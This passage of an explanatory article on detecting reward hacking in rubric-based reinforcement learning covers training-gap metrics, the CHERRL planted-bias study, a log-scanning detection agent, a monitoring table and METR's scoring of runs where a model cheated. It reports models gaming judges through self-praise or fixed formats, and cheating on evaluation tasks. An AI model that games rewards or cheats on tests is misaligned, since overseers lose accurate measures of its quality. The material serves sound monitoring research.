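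$$\Delta=\text{average of}\ \big(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of one answer. If $\Delta$ is −0.3, a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it, since $e^{-0.3}=0.74$. A value near zero means the model already writes without the rubric much as it would with it.

The signal works because a model that can read the rubric follows it well. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored answers written with the rubric in view between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the model's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The gap between the two therefore measures progress towards a fairly fixed and much better target.

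Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the last check, so it gave no reason to stop. In medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

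But the gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because it measures progress toward the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a model starts to exploit one. CHERRL, a test environment published in June 2026, avoids this problem by adding a known bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The score without the bonus serves as the clean reference.

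They date the start of hacking to the step when the average gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold and the chosen feature appears in at least a certain share of the highest-scoring answers. They try 12 combinations of thresholds, from a gap of 0.08 and a share of 15% up to 0.12 and 30%, and use the most common starting step.

Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model led to hacking in six of eight settings. In the other two, the model never exploited the bonus during training.

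| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings and kind closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

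The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Hacking tended to start later when the ratio was low, perhaps because training on the real task discouraged the feature at first. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a run with no hacking in 400 steps can still start hacking in the next 100.

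General benchmarks could fail to detect the damage. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise had its score on an instruction-following test fall from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a model that compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs without access to the clean scores. It compares early and late answers, guesses the shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began. The better version's estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of them. Self-praise at the end of one answer may look harmless, and becomes suspicious only when nearly every late answer includes it. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't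 show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### A monitoring procedure

A team needs to know whether its training judge is simply generous or whether the model is exploiting it. Suppose an answer truly meets a share $q$ of its criteria. The judge wrongly credits a share $f$ of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share $g$ of the met ones. The training score is then

$$T=q(1-g)+(1-q)f=f+(1-f-g)\,q$$

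If $f$ and $g$ stay constant and add up to less than 1, $T$ rises only when $q$ rises. With $f=0.2$ and $g=0.05$, raising $q$ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the training score from 0.425 to 0.5. The judge overestimates quality in both cases, but the overestimate shrinks from 0.125 to 0.1. If the training score rises while true quality falls, the error rates must have changed, which happens when the model moves towards answers that the judge grades inaccurately.

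The reference judges also make mistakes, so a gap that widens while both scores rise is only a warning. The reference judges might be less sensitive to real improvements. Scores that move in opposite directions on the same prompts are much stronger evidence that reward and quality have diverged.

The team can record each part of the reward, the length of the answers, and the distance from the original model at every step, because these measurements take little compute. Every 25 steps or so, the team should save a checkpoint and run it on a fixed set of held-out prompts (Mahmoud and colleagues used 300). Both the training judge and the reference judges should grade the checkpoint's answers on each criterion, so that the team can calculate the exploitation rate.

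Several times during the run, judges who haven't been given the rubric should compare the current model's answers with the original model's. People should make some of these comparisons, and should also read the highest-scoring answers from early and late in the run side by side.

| Training judge | Reference judges with the rubric | Judges without the rubric | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
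| Up | Up | Up | Real improvement | Continue |
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | The model exploits the judge | Return to the best checkpoint, read the false credits, and improve the judge or the wording |
| Up | Up | Down | The rubric omits something | Add what is missing, such as penalties for errors and padding, and rescore old checkpoints |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Training has stalled | Check whether the reward still separates good answers from bad ones |

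One low score isn't enough reason to stop training. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.014. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell by only 0.019 from its peak to step 450. Using the same prompts each time removes some of this noise, but the team should still wait for two or three low scores in a row. Waiting only uses more computing time, because the earlier checkpoints are still available and Gao and colleagues' curve is flat near its peak.

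If the team responds to an exploit by adding the reference judges to the reward, it will need new judges to check quality. The final evaluation also needs evidence that the team did not use to choose the checkpoint.

The cart's operators can follow the same procedure with fewer checks. At every tenth checkpoint, they could review the ceiling footage from one shift and compare the contacts it shows with the sensor's count. If the sensor always records about three-quarters of the contacts, they can correct for the undercount. If that share falls to a half while the recorded count improves, they should stop and look at which corner is hitting the shelves. They would then base the final judgement on the records of damaged goods.

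### Scoring runs that cheated

Even a careful team will find some exploits only in the final evaluation, and it then has to decide how to score those runs. That decision can affect the results more than the differences between models do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. It then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counts the runs in which the model cheated. The largest figure is over 20 times the smallest, and METR doesn't regard the figures as robust.

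A simpler, invented test shows how this happens. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluators leave out the cheated runs, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. With a pass mark of 50%, the model fails only if cheating counts as failure.

Counting cheating as failure is the right choice for measuring how often the model does the work as intended. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs where it cheated assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. The best solution is to close the loophole and run those tasks again, but this isn't always possible.

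A final report should therefore give the number of cheated runs, explain how the evaluators identified them, and show the result under each scoring rule. The identification method matters even under the strictest rule. If reviewers in this example had caught only 20 of the 30 cheated runs, the other 10 would have counted as honest successes, and the model would have scored 50% instead of 40%.
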